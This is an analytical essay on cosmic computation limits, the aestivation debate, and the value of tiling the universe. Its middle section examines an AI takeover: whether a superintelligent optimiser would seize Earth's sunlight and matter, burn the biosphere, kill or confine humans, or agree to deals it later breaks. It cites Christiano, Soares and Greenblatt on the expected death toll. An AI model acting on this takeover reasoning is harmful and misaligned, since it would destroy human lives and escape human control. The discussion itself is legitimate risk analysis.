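In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman worked out how much information a single observer could process in the whole future of an accelerating universe. They imagined a shell of self-copying machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning all the matter they meet into radiation and beaming it back to the observer.

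The machines can usefully go only half as far as the horizon, because a beam sent from any farther never gets back. That leaves an eighth of the volume. Expansion stretches the returning light and drains its energy, on average to an eighth of what the machines sent. The observer therefore collects 1/64 of the energy in matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. (Allowing for the matter that still slows the expansion would roughly double this.)

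To convert this energy into bits, we need the lowest temperature at which the observer could ever run a computer. An accelerating universe never gets colder than about 2.7 × 10^-30 K, because its horizon gives off very faint radiation at that temperature. The Landauer limit there is 2.6 × 10^-53 joules per bit, so the energy is enough for 1.35 × 10^120 bits. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it would reach this bound in about 600 years.

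Having the distant machines do the computing themselves and send back answers yields only about a sixth as much, since each has to finish before it loses contact. But Proof doesn't need answers sent back, because its score is the number of lines checked, including those checked in galaxies permanently out of contact. Clip and Bliss don't need anything sent back either. If nothing has to be returned, all the matter in Ord's reachable universe would be worth roughly 100 times Krauss and Starkman's figure.

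Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that life could last forever on a finite store of energy by thinking ever more slowly, with long hibernations, as the universe cooled. The temperature floor rules this out, because the plan requires a universe that keeps getting colder. Krauss and Starkman's earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, concluded that no civilisation can last forever in a universe with a cosmological constant.

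### The case for waiting

Krauss and Starkman's 10^120 depends on using energy at a temperature that the universe won't reach for a very long time. Sandberg and colleagues argued that a civilisation bent on computing should therefore collect its resources, store them, and go to sleep. They called this *aestivation*, the word for sleeping through a hot season, and offered it as an answer to Fermi's question of why we see no aliens. Their argument runs as follows:

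1. Even a computer that works reversibly has to erase its errors, and erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.
2. The best place to dump the heat is the coldest thing around, which is the radiation left over from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 K.
3. That radiation cools as space expands. Each doubling of distances halves its temperature and so doubles the number of bits that a joule can erase.
4. The cooling stops when the radiation is as cold as the horizon, in about 1.4 × 10^12 years.

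By then the temperature will have fallen by a factor of 10^30, so the Earth's mass-energy could erase more bits than the mass-energy of the observable universe could today.

The date is probably too early. Ćirković and Radujkov pointed out in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* that other sources of radiation, such as evaporating black holes and perhaps decaying protons, will keep the universe warmer than the Big Bang's leftover light alone would. The universe could take many orders of magnitude longer to reach its minimum temperature.

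Sandberg and colleagues also list several reasons why nobody would get the full 10^30, and these do more damage than the abstract suggests.

The computer heats itself. They consider one that fills a sphere 160 million light years in radius and sheds heat from its surface. If it uses a single watt in total, it settles at 2.8 × 10^-11 K, about 10^19 times as hot as the horizon. Running more slowly helps, but the number of bits it can erase with a fixed store of energy grows only as the fourth root of the time it takes. Taking 10,000 times as long buys ten times as many bits. (The surface is also a tall order. Covering that sphere with carbon one atom thick would take about six times the mass of all the solid matter in the table's supercluster.)

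Bits can't shrink or cool indefinitely. Below about 10^-8 K, the main obstacle is quantum tunnelling rather than heat. A particle can slip through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb, and further cooling doesn't prevent this. At the horizon temperature, tunnelling would still permit about 10^75 bits in the supercluster, but each would have to weigh less than an electron. Because matter comes in discrete particles, the practical number is about 10^69. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an optimiser might sensibly start computing when the sky cools to 10^-8 K, about 270 billion years from now.

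Cold things also lose heat extremely slowly. At 10^-8 K the sphere radiates away the entropy of one erased bit almost instantly, but at 10^-30 K it needs 10^17 years, and the computer would pause for that long after each erasure.

The next table applies these corrections to the usable mass of a supercluster, about 2 × 10^45 kilograms, all turned into energy.

| When and how the energy is used | Working temperature | Bits erased | Gain from waiting |
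|---|---|---|---|
| Now, at the temperature of the sky | 2.7 K | 7 × 10^84 | None |
| Later, finishing within 10^33 years, in case protons decay | 8 × 10^-6 K | 3 × 10^90 | 400,000 times |
| Later, over about 6 × 10^44 years | 10^-8 K | 2 × 10^93 | 300 million times |
| At the horizon temperature | About 10^-30 K | About 10^115 | About 10^30 times |

Sandberg and colleagues give 10^80 erasures for the second row. This must be a slip, because the computer could perform more than that without waiting. The power and temperature they use give about 10^90.

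A gain of 300 million is still enormous, but the optimiser must keep its stores safe to collect it. With distances doubling every 12 billion years, a stored joule gains value at about 6 billionths of a percent a year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of losing the store, to a rival, an accident or a change in the optimiser's own objective, is below about one in 17 billion. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a mature civilisation has minimised its risks, but getting them below this threshold would be very demanding.

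### The reply: entropy can go somewhere else

In 2019 Bennett and colleagues objected to the second step. A computer has to put the entropy of its errors somewhere, but any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium can absorb some of it, as the sky can. As we saw earlier, each bit of negentropy in that matter can erase one bit of error at any temperature.

Their example has two bodies at different temperatures. To put numbers on it, take two blocks that each absorb 1,000 joules for every degree of warming, one at 400 K and the other at 200 K. An engine between them lets heat flow from the hot block to the cold one and uses the work to wipe a memory, pushing the memory's entropy into the cold block. It can continue until both blocks are at 300 K. The entropy of the blocks has then risen by

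1,000 × ln(300²/(400 × 200)) = 118 joules per kelvin

Dividing by k ln 2 gives 1.2 × 10^25 bits erased. This result doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so the blocks would erase as many bits a trillion years from now. If someone pushed the blocks together today, they would also end up at 300 K, but no bits would be erased.

To find the hidden assumption, Bennett and colleagues built a model in which the 2017 argument does work. It needs an odd battery that can supply huge amounts of energy but can't absorb entropy. The entropy from every erased bit must then go to the sky, which takes less energy when the sky is colder. Real stores of energy, such as stars, gas and planets, can absorb plenty of entropy. Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised the original argument fairly. He and his 2017 co-authors don't appear to have published an answer, and Ord repeated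 the waiting argument in 2021, noting in a footnote that Bennett and colleagues had questioned it.

Waiting helps once both blocks are at 300 K, when the only temperature difference left is between them and the sky. The 600,000 joules they still hold are enough to erase about 2 × 10^28 bits with today's sky as the heat sink, or about 2 × 10^58 with a sky at the horizon temperature. An optimiser that kept drawing on the difference as the sky cooled would get almost nothing beyond the first round, because it would never let a large difference build up.

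Bennett and colleagues conclude that an optimiser has no reason to start waiting before it controls all the matter it can reach and has run all of it down to equilibrium. Even then, it could put off the wait by using a little spare matter to build an empty box, trapping some of the sky's radiation inside, and dumping its entropy there. Entropy in the box stays under the optimiser's control, and the optimiser can still take advantage of a colder sky later. It can repeat this for as long as it can find material for boxes.

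They are right that computing early need not waste anything. But in the block example, nearly all the erasures still come at the end, from the leftover heat, and an optimiser gets them only if it has kept that heat until then. Keeping the heat is difficult near a star. The Sun's output over one year would heat rock with the Earth's mass by about two million degrees, so a Dyson swarm can't store its waste heat in the planets. It has to radiate the heat into space now, and so loses the extra erasures it could have made later. To follow the 2019 method strictly, an optimiser would have to stop the stars from burning and use their fuel slowly.

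Bennett and colleagues also doubt that the bonus would hold in a more realistic model. The thinning radiation might take too long to absorb heat, no insulation is perfect, and the sky's radiation within any finite region may be too limited to absorb heat indefinitely. They say this last problem could invalidate both sides of the argument.

### What an optimiser would do first

On either view, an optimiser starts by taking matter. In the 2017 version, it spreads quickly while the galaxies are still within reach, then goes dormant. It leaves machines to keep latecomers from using up its stores, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that these might, for example, stop young civilisations from launching self-copying probes. In the 2019 version, the optimiser spreads just as quickly but starts computing at once. It has an extra reason to take matter that seems useless, because even a cold rock at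 equilibrium, which has no free energy, can be made into the wall of a box.

Bennett and colleagues note that this applies to any project that uses work to move matter around, not only to computing. Their example is galaxy-scale art, where friction plays the role that errors play in a computer. Clip's paperclip production is also such a project. Clip would benefit even less than Proof from a cold sky, because it runs short of iron before energy and permanently loses the iron in every galaxy that drifts out of range.

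Bliss may gain nothing by waiting either. A living brain has to stay at about 310 K and needs its 20 watts however cold the sky is. A chip that works far above the Landauer limit also needs the same power however cold the sky is. The argument for waiting applies only to an optimiser whose hardware is so efficient that the temperature of its surroundings limits it, which for Proof means improving on today's chips about a millionfold.

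After about 150 billion years, the parts of such an empire can no longer reach or signal one another. This wouldn't lower the score of any of the three, but the parts could no longer correct one another if their objectives drifted. Ord points out that a civilisation would have to settle its direction before then.

### If the expansion changes course

All of these plans assume that dark energy stays constant, and cosmologists have become less sure of that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona is mapping millions of galaxies to measure how fast the universe has expanded at different times. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, DESI's first three years of data disagree with a constant dark energy at 2.3 sigma. Sigma measures how unlikely a result is to be chance, and physicists want 5 before they claim a discovery. Adding other observations raises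 the figure to between 2.8 and 4.2, depending on which catalogue of exploding stars the analysts use. The analysis of all five years of data should appear in 2027.

Turyshev (2026), in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2*, calls the mismatch mild and shows how small errors in the measured brightness of those explosions could look like a changing dark energy. A stronger claim, from November 2025, was that the expansion is already slowing, but *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) reports on research that disputes it.

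A modest change in dark energy would still leave most galaxies out of reach, as long as the expansion of the universe kept accelerating. If the acceleration faded away, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a traveller could eventually reach, though most of their matter might have decayed before the traveller arrived. Waiting carries more risk, because the universe might eventually collapse in a "Big Crunch", which Schilling (2026) mentions as a remote possibility in *Dark energy could be fading*. A collapsing universe heats up, so an optimiser that had saved its resources for a colder universe would gain nothing from waiting.

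### A sky with no visible engineering

Astronomers have found no sign that anyone has rebuilt a galaxy. A swarm around a star turns the star's light into infrared heat, and Sandberg and colleagues think observations already rule out large-scale projects of that kind. They think observations also rule out, in the regions surveyed so far, any civilisation trying to gather as much mass as possible in one place. They estimate that such a civilisation could collect a few thousand times the mass of a supercluster, but it would burn over 90% of the matter within its reach to do so, and the glare would be easy to detect.

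This is evidence against slow, wasteful tilers in the part of the universe whose light has reached us. It's much weaker evidence against fast ones, because light from their first projects arrives only shortly before they do. If a tiler started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light, we would have a billion years to notice it. At 99% of the speed of light, we would have about ten million. Ord adds that a tiler that delayed its visible work in each galaxy could stay hidden until it reached us. If one had arrived here long ago, we probably wouldn't exist to observe it.

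Aestivation would have explained how the sky could look empty while old civilisations own most of it. Bennett and colleagues' reply removes much of the motive for keeping so quiet. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, offer a milder version, in which computing civilisations move to the cold outskirts of the Milky Way, where few people have looked. It relies on the same link between cold surroundings and efficient computing, so the same objection weakens it. (Bennett and colleagues do remark that dark matter would be an excellent way to store mass without wasting its negentropy, if someone knew how to make it.)

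None of this shows that tiling is physically impossible, because the sky would look the same if conversion were easy but nobody within view had ever built a machine that could start it.

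## What it would cost the optimiser to leave the Earth alone

Many people answer tiling scenarios by arguing that an AI that can reach billions of galaxies doesn't need one small planet. The arithmetic seems to support this. The Earth catches R²/(4d²) of the Sun's light, where R is the Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, which comes to 4.5 × 10^-10, or less than half a billionth. If Bliss had a full swarm and let that light through, it would give up 9 × 10^15 of its 2 × 10^25 living brains.

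That is the least the optimiser could give up by leaving the Earth alone. It is a minute share, but it comes to about a million brains for every person now alive.

### A gap in the swarm

If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance and the Sun were a point, the gap needed to let sunlight reach the Earth would be a disc 4,900 kilometres across. The gap has to follow the Earth, so over a year it sweeps out a band around the swarm. That band covers about 4 × 10^-5 of a sphere at Mercury's distance, nearly 100,000 times the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth.

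The Sun is really a disc 1.4 million kilometres wide. For the whole Earth to see all of it, the gap must be as wide as a beam that narrows from the Sun's width to the Earth's. Mercury's distance is 38.7% of the way along, so half the width of the beam there is

0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,400 km = about 429,000 km

A band that extends this far on either side of the plane of the Earth's orbit covers 0.74% of the sphere (429,000/57,900,000). The optimiser can't leave the band empty, because every free orbit around the Sun crosses that plane twice or lies within it.

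It would be easier to let the collectors pass between the Earth and the Sun, turning them edge-on whenever they would block the Earth's sunlight. The gap would cover only 1.4 × 10^-5 of the sphere at any moment, and a typical collector would have to turn edge-on for a few hours every few decades. Something would have to keep steering the collectors, though, because broken ones would drift into the gap.

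Nearly all the light that passes through the gap misses the Earth, so collectors farther out could catch it. Even for the full 0.74% band, a ring just beyond the Earth's orbit would need only about a tenth of the main swarm's area. Such a ring would bring the lasting loss of light back down towards 4.5 × 10^-10.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay on this subject pointed out that heat would be another problem. Besides its usual sunlight through the gap, the Earth would receive about the same amount of power in infrared from the swarm. It would absorb up to 580 watts per square metre, well above the 300 or so that a very humid Earth might be able to radiate. To keep the Earth habitable, the optimiser would also have to point the swarm's radiators away from the planet or shield the planet from them.

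### Matter and time

An optimiser could use the Earth's matter as well as its sunlight. Clip needs iron, and the Earth has about half of the iron in the rocky planets. The table uses the totals from earlier sections to show how quickly the Earth's share shrinks as an optimiser expands. The energy column compares the sunlight that reaches the Earth with all the energy Proof or Bliss could use.

| What the optimiser can reach | Earth's share of Clip's iron | Earth's share of the energy |
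|---|---|---|
| The Earth alone | All | All |
| Full swarm and the four rocky planets | About half | 4.5 × 10^-10 |
| The Sun, dismantled | 0.07% | 3 × 10^-11 |
| Stars within range of probes at 99% of light speed | 10^-23 | 3 × 10^-31 |

The optimiser may lose much more from delay than from giving up the Earth's matter. To protect the Earth's climate, it would have to move its industry into space before the waste heat became dangerous, which could slow its growth. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thought the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

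They didn't show a calculation, but we can make a rough one from the heat limits. Suppose a careful optimiser stops growing on Earth when its waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight. A careless one continues until the surface is as hot as boiling water, which allows 180 times as much waste heat, or seven and a half more doublings. If industry in space doubles half as fast at first, the careful optimiser loses the time seven and a half doublings take on Earth. That is a month if industry on Earth doubles every four days, and seven and a half years if it doubles every year. If industry grows equally fast in space, moving early may cause almost no delay.

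The reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay puts about 2 × 10^-11 of it out of reach, and a delay of seven and a half years puts 1.5 × 10^-9 out of reach. Christiano estimated that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources by killing humans, and the loss from a month's delay is within that range.

In absolute terms, losing a month would mean losing at least 17 billion stars. Clip would make about 3 × 10^39 fewer paperclips. That is over a trillion times the number it could make from all the iron in the Earth. An optimiser that counts only its final product would therefore rather give up the Earth's iron than lose the month.

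### Rivals, and who might build them

These estimates assume that humans don't threaten the optimiser. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The first might find it easier to take humanity apart than to protect all its infrastructure against the next one.

He is right in one respect, because a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything to a rival is a bigger expected loss than giving up the Earth's sunlight. But an optimiser can prevent people from building a rival without killing them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who largely agrees with Christiano, replied that several superintelligent police for each human would use little energy compared with what keeps a human alive. Christiano thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the danger from humans to below one in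 a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

Killing everyone has risks too. Matthew Barnett, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that people fight hard when someone tries to kill them, and that other AIs might come to fear an AI that did it. Even small losses from people's resistance would be reason enough to leave them alone if they exceeded the benefit of killing them. He compared the case to the United States, which could easily invade Costa Rica, a country with no army, but has nothing to gain by it.

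Others answered that an AI with sufficiently advanced technology could kill everyone before anybody responded, so resistance would hardly hinder it. However, attacking humanity to save a month wouldn't be worthwhile if it added more than about one chance in 60 billion of losing everything. If leaving humanity alone added more risk than that, attacking would be worthwhile even if it saved no time. At this stage an optimiser would mostly be choosing the safer option, and the value of the Earth's sunlight would hardly affect its decision.

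### Why the order of events matters

The Earth is a negligible part of what an optimiser might eventually own, but at the beginning it is almost everything the optimiser has, because its chips, power stations and factories are all here.

Living things show the difference well. Soares mentions that an AI could burn the biosphere for fuel to speed up its early work. By the newer estimate of their mass, all living things contain about 2 × 10^22 joules of chemical energy. This would supply humanity's present energy use for 33 years, which might be very useful to a young optimiser. The Sun gives off the same amount in 55 microseconds. (People would add very little. A human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for four paperclips.)

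People's importance to the optimiser also changes. At first it needs them to run the power stations and make the chips, so it has a reason to keep them alive even if they are a threat. Once it has a swarm, it no longer needs them, but they are no longer a threat and sparing them would take very little of its resources. The most dangerous period is probably between the two, when machines can maintain themselves but most of their industry is still on the Earth. During that period the optimiser doesn't need people, they could still interfere with it, and it has the most to gain from ignoring the climate.

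Competition makes this period worse. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. A month's delay can greatly change each AI's share of the resources they eventually obtain, even though it barely changes the total. If industry doubles every four days, an AI that loses a month falls behind by a factor of about 180. An AI that would willingly give up a billionth of its resources to spare people might not risk losing nearly all its resources to do so.

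### A small price is still a price

The best-known reply to the argument that space is large is Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He compared asking a superintelligence to leave the Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth $170 billion, for $77. The $77 is the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as the Earth's share of the Sun's light, and Arnault won't send you the money just because he can afford it.

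Readers objected that Arnault does give to charity. One estimated his gifts at about $100 million, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Others noted that billions of people might want $77 from Arnault, while there is only one Earth to spare. Another reader replied that humans are one of many things an AI could help, including all the earlier AIs that led to it. But humans have an unusual claim on its attention because they built the first of those AIs.

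Yudkowsky was making a narrower claim, and he is right that an optimiser with no interest in the Earth does slightly better by taking all the light, however much there is. Clip is such an optimiser. The size of the universe reduces the relative loss from sparing the Earth, but it doesn't give Clip any reason to accept that loss.

He also expected that waiting for an AI with modest ambitions wouldn't help. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a reason to expect that somebody will eventually build an ambitious AI, but not to think that the ambitious AI will care only about its main goal.

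### How slight can concern be?

Christiano replies that people and societies spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on wildlife, strangers, and even gods they doubt exist. For humanity as a whole, a trillionth is about $100 a year. He argues that a trained AI's preferences will probably be messy, so they could easily include a little concern for the civilisation that made it. He doesn't find this reassuring, and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

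Soares agreed that an AI with a slight preference for "something kinda like humans" was moderately likely. He had written about a completely indifferent AI, and mostly left it to other arguments to show whether real AIs would be indifferent. Shulman thought this distinction mattered a lot. He said that if people will probably survive a takeover, it is misleading to tell them that they will almost certainly die.

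The question came up again in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greenblatt, in notes written partly because of a separate disagreement, thinks it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. He guesses an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that something would stop slight motivation from being enough. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motivation would exist and be enough.

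Given an AI takeover, Greenblatt puts the chance that rapid industrial expansion causes human extinction at 15%. If that doesn't happen, he expects the struggle for control to kill about a quarter of people on average. After adding a smaller allowance for AIs that actively want people dead, he puts the overall chance of extinction at 25% and expects about half of all people to die. He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the figures are best read as his opinion.

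Much depends on what "slight" means. One reader of the notes from Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, so it would give up the whole solar system to avoid that. The reader concluded that such an AI would also slow its industry to keep people alive.

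But if we include the loss of distant stars, it probably wouldn't. This AI places a fixed value on human lives, which is large compared with the value of one star but tiny compared with that of a universe. Eight billion points are worth eight million stars, and a month's delay loses at least 17 billion stars, so the AI would accept a delay of at most about 20 minutes.

Greenblatt means a different kind of concern, in which the AI will spend a billionth of whatever it has to keep humans alive. Diminishing returns can have the same effect. With the logarithmic score from earlier, a month's delay lowers an AI's score by only about 7 × 10^-12 points, so the AI would wait if it valued human survival at a billionth of a point. Whether slight concern could save humanity therefore depends as much on the shape of an AI's objective as on whether the AI is concerned at all. We know very little about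 which shape to expect, so Greenblatt's 20% seems low.

An impatient optimiser would also lose more by leaving the Earth alone. At the 1% yearly discount used earlier, a month's delay reduces the value of what it later gains by about 0.08%, which is tens of millions of times more than the share of reachable stars lost in that time. Greenblatt counts impatience among the reasons why an AI's slight concern for humans might not be enough to protect them, though he adds that an impatient AI would have less reason to take over and might be more willing to accept a deal.

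### Concern for what?

An AI could also care about the wrong thing. People who decide to preserve nature may still change it to suit their tastes, for instance by ending the suffering of wild animals. Soares expects that an AI that cared about something like humans would do the same, and might replace us with an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as survival. The reader with the points system imagined crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day.

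These outcomes would satisfy a concern that an AI developed because its training rewarded human approval. They would also require few resources, so an AI that devoted a billionth of its resources to them would have used up everything it had set aside for humans without helping anyone now alive.

A reasonable reply is that someone who wants to help a weaker creature, and can talk to it, usually asks what it wants and stops if it objects. An AI with that kind of concern wouldn't need a perfect theory of human welfare to see that people don't want to be killed. But it would have to care about the wishes of particular people who already exist. An AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged has no reason to favour them over the imitations. The disagreement is about which kind of concern training tends to produce, and neither side has much evidence.

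An AI that cared about living people still might not protect the Earth. Greenblatt thinks preserving the planet would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and keeping people alive in shelters would take even less. Running scanned copies of their brains might take a trillionth or less. An AI that devoted only a very small share of its resources to kindness could boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter. By Yudkowsky's figures, eight billion human bodies need only 800 billion watts, about 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output, although growing food would take far more.

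### Trade

An optimiser that cares nothing for people might still spare them if they had something to trade. Economists have known for two centuries that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than the other, yet trade cuts its work from 26 hours to 25 and the slower country's from 50 to 45.

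The theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with taking the other country's land. If people living on a square kilometre of sunlit land could earn Clip one paperclip an hour, and machines on the same land could make a thousand, Clip would do better to replace the people. Horses lost most of their work to cars in much the same way, despite comparative advantage.

Barnett replied that workers trade with billionaires every day and that most countries without armies don't get invaded. But a billionaire can't replace a worker with a cheaper machine built from the worker's own body and food supply, and the law would protect the worker if the billionaire tried. Other readers doubted that such laws would bind a superintelligence. Barnett's examples fit a world of many roughly equal AIs better than one that a single optimiser controls.

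Christiano and Greenblatt both suggest that distant civilisations might also give an AI something in return for keeping its creators alive, and Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. In *acausal trade*, the parties never have to meet. Each does what the other would want because it expects the other to reason in the same way. In a simpler version, the AI may suspect that it is in a simulation where its makers are testing whether it will spare them. One reader asked whether the AI should put the chance of this above 4.5 × 10^-10, the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth.

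Clip probably should suspect that it is being tested, since almost nobody can be sure enough to rule that out. For Clip to act on the suspicion, however, testers would have to reward mercy with paperclips more often than other testers rewarded different behaviour. The reader who proposed the points system gave aliens a 5 to 10% chance of supplying a reason to keep humans alive, and put the total chance from all sources at no more than 10 to 15%. Soares called the idea of cooperating with distant strangers who reason alike "mumbojumbo".

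Trade between people and the AI also has a timing problem. People have the most to offer early, while the AI still needs their factories and electricity, but they need it to keep its side of the bargain later, when it needs nothing from them. An AI that expects to take over has strong reason to agree to such a deal but very little reason to keep it unless someone else can enforce it.

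## What a converted universe would be worth

Suppose nobody bargains with the optimiser or stops it, and it converts every star its probes can reach at 99% of the speed of light. Clip leaves 2 × 10^50 paperclips. Proof checks 3 × 10^81 lines and leaves a very large number in a counter. Bliss, using living brain tissue, produces 4 × 10^63 seconds of pleasure as strong as a person ever feels. More than 10^54 people would each have to spend eighty years at their happiest to feel as much.

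Whether a converted universe would be good depends partly on what wellbeing is. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes three main accounts. Wellbeing may depend only on conscious experience, on getting what you want, or also on "objective" goods such as knowledge and friendship. In ordinary life we rarely have to choose between these accounts, because money, health and education help people on all of them. But somebody who could design minds from scratch could make minds that do well on one account and badly on another.

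### What makes a life go well

*Hedonists* think that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. Agony is plainly bad for the person in it. Friendship and knowledge look much less attractive if we imagine them bringing no joy, so hedonists conclude that the joy was what mattered. On this theory, Clip's and Proof's worlds are worth nothing (setting aside any satisfaction the AI takes in its work). Bliss's world is the best anyone could make from the same stars, provided Bliss's definition of pleasure is right.

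The philosopher Roger Crisp described a hard case for hedonism. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, which feels only a faint pleasure but can live as long as it likes. Haydn lived 77 years, so if an hour of his life contains a million times as much pleasure as an hour of the oyster's, the oyster's total pleasure exceeds his after 77 million years. Few people would choose the oyster however long it lived. A hedonist can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about periods as long as 77 million years.

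On *desire theories*, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what they want. One advantage is that nobody else decides what is good for you. But the minds Bostrom described, which have no memory or language, may not want anything, in which case their bliss doesn't count. If they want the feeling to continue, and it does, their bliss may count in full. Desires that are very easy to satisfy are a hard case for these theories. An optimiser could fill the universe with minds whose only wish is for seven to be a prime number, and by this standard their lives would go well.

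*Objective-list theories* explain why a contented life built on a lie seems to lack something. Their weakness is that someone has to decide what goes on the list, and its goods are supposed to improve your life even if you neither want nor enjoy them. The minds in Bliss have only pleasure, without friends or knowledge. Proof looks more promising because knowledge is on nearly every list, but knowledge requires someone who knows, and Proof may not be conscious of anything it checks. It also scores a point for any line, however trivial, which gives it an incentive to avoid difficult mathematics and confirm simple sums like 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3 for as long as it runs.

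Other theories judge a world as a whole. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. If variety is part of what makes a world good, the first blissful mind might be worth a great deal and the trillionth copy almost nothing, even if each copy has its own experience. But the worth of a life would then depend on what exists elsewhere. If distant aliens have already lived every kind of life, a happy child born on Earth adds no variety, yet it is hard to believe that the child's life is worth less as a result.

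The table leaves out what the conversion destroyed and any suffering it caused.

| Theory | Clip's world | Proof's world | Bliss's world, if its minds feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Nothing | Nothing | The best possible |
| Desire satisfaction | Nothing | Nothing | A vast amount if the minds want their bliss, otherwise nothing |
| Objective lists | Nothing | Nothing, unless proofs that nobody understands are knowledge | Pleasure without the other goods |
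| Variety | Next to nothing | Next to nothing | Little more than one such mind |

### The case for hedonium

Many people find hedonium absurd because it is the same everywhere, but hedonism alone isn't the cause of that sameness. As we saw with squiggles, tiling follows from adding up the scores of separate regions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this holds for moral views too. The arrangement worth copying might be a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, or an entire planet with a long history. So someone who values friendship and knowledge, and who adds up the value of lives, would also tile the universe, but with larger tiles. Someone who objects to tiling itself has to stop adding up value this way, and then faces the problem of the child and the aliens.

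If we do add, we still have to decide which tile is best. Hedonists can argue that experience may get far better than anything we know. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said much the same about a few seconds of the bliss his epilepsy brought. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, but they also cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. All of these people had ordinary human brains, and brains designed differently might feel much more intense pleasure. This is decent evidence that pleasure varies enormously, but not that it would survive the removal of everything around it, such as the person Russell loved.

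Qualia Computing's *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019) suggests that *utilitronium*, another name for hedonium, would presumably feel more sublime than any bodily pleasure. It asks whether it is so outrageous to see the history of life as a series of stepping-stones to such a state. For the foreseeable future, however, it recommends "gradients" of intelligent bliss, even to strict utilitarians. A person living on a gradient would always feel good but would feel better or worse as events changed. Those differences could still guide what they did and give them a reason to put out a fire, which uniform ecstasy would not.

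The philosopher David Pearce describes himself on HedWeb as a *negative utilitarian*, someone who thinks that only reducing suffering matters for its own sake, though people often name him as a defender of utilitronium. He still wants superhuman bliss for all sentient beings, because he counts even a twinge of disappointment as something to eliminate. He argues that classical utilitarianism would oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful super-civilisation with a spreading wave of utilitronium, and he counts it in favour of his own view that it has no such implication. He is right about the classical view, because if utilitronium gave even 1% more pleasure per joule than the super-civilisation, replacing everyone would soon increase total pleasure.

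The forum post *Morally valuable post-human futures?* questions the idea of hedonium but reports that some effective altruists rate it and several other post-human futures as highly positive, and that some would make such futures a goal. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

### The case against it

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Nozick concluded that we want to do things and be in touch with reality, not just feel as if we are. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and roughly half chose to stay. So people seem to refuse to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they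 already have.

Even if we fully accept Nozick's example, it shows only that people with plans and attachments care about more than pleasure, not that pleasure is worthless in a mind without plans or attachments. If pleasure is one of several goods whose values add up, the pleasure of 10^54 lifetimes in Bliss's world still counts, even though that world lacks friendship. Hedonium is close to worthless only if other goods yield far more value from the same resources, or if pleasure loses its value when they are missing.

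Yudkowsky defends something like the second possibility in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future without a detailed inheritance of human values will contain almost nothing of worth, and illustrates this by removing one value at a time. A mind that lacks only boredom replays a single excellent experience forever. A mind that wants the feelings people enjoy, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, feels that it has helped a friend when it has no friend. A mind that values everything except experience makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. Bliss's world has the first two defects, and Proof's world has the third.

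Yudkowsky claims that human boredom isn't universal, and that most optimisers would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. This is persuasive, and Bliss does exactly this. He also claims that such a future is worth almost nothing, but he relies mostly on the reader's reaction to support this. A hedonist can answer that nobody in Bliss's world is bored. Yudkowsky would reply that we want the world itself to be varied, and that this preference still applies when its inhabitants don't share it. Neither side can settle this without assuming its own view of what matters.

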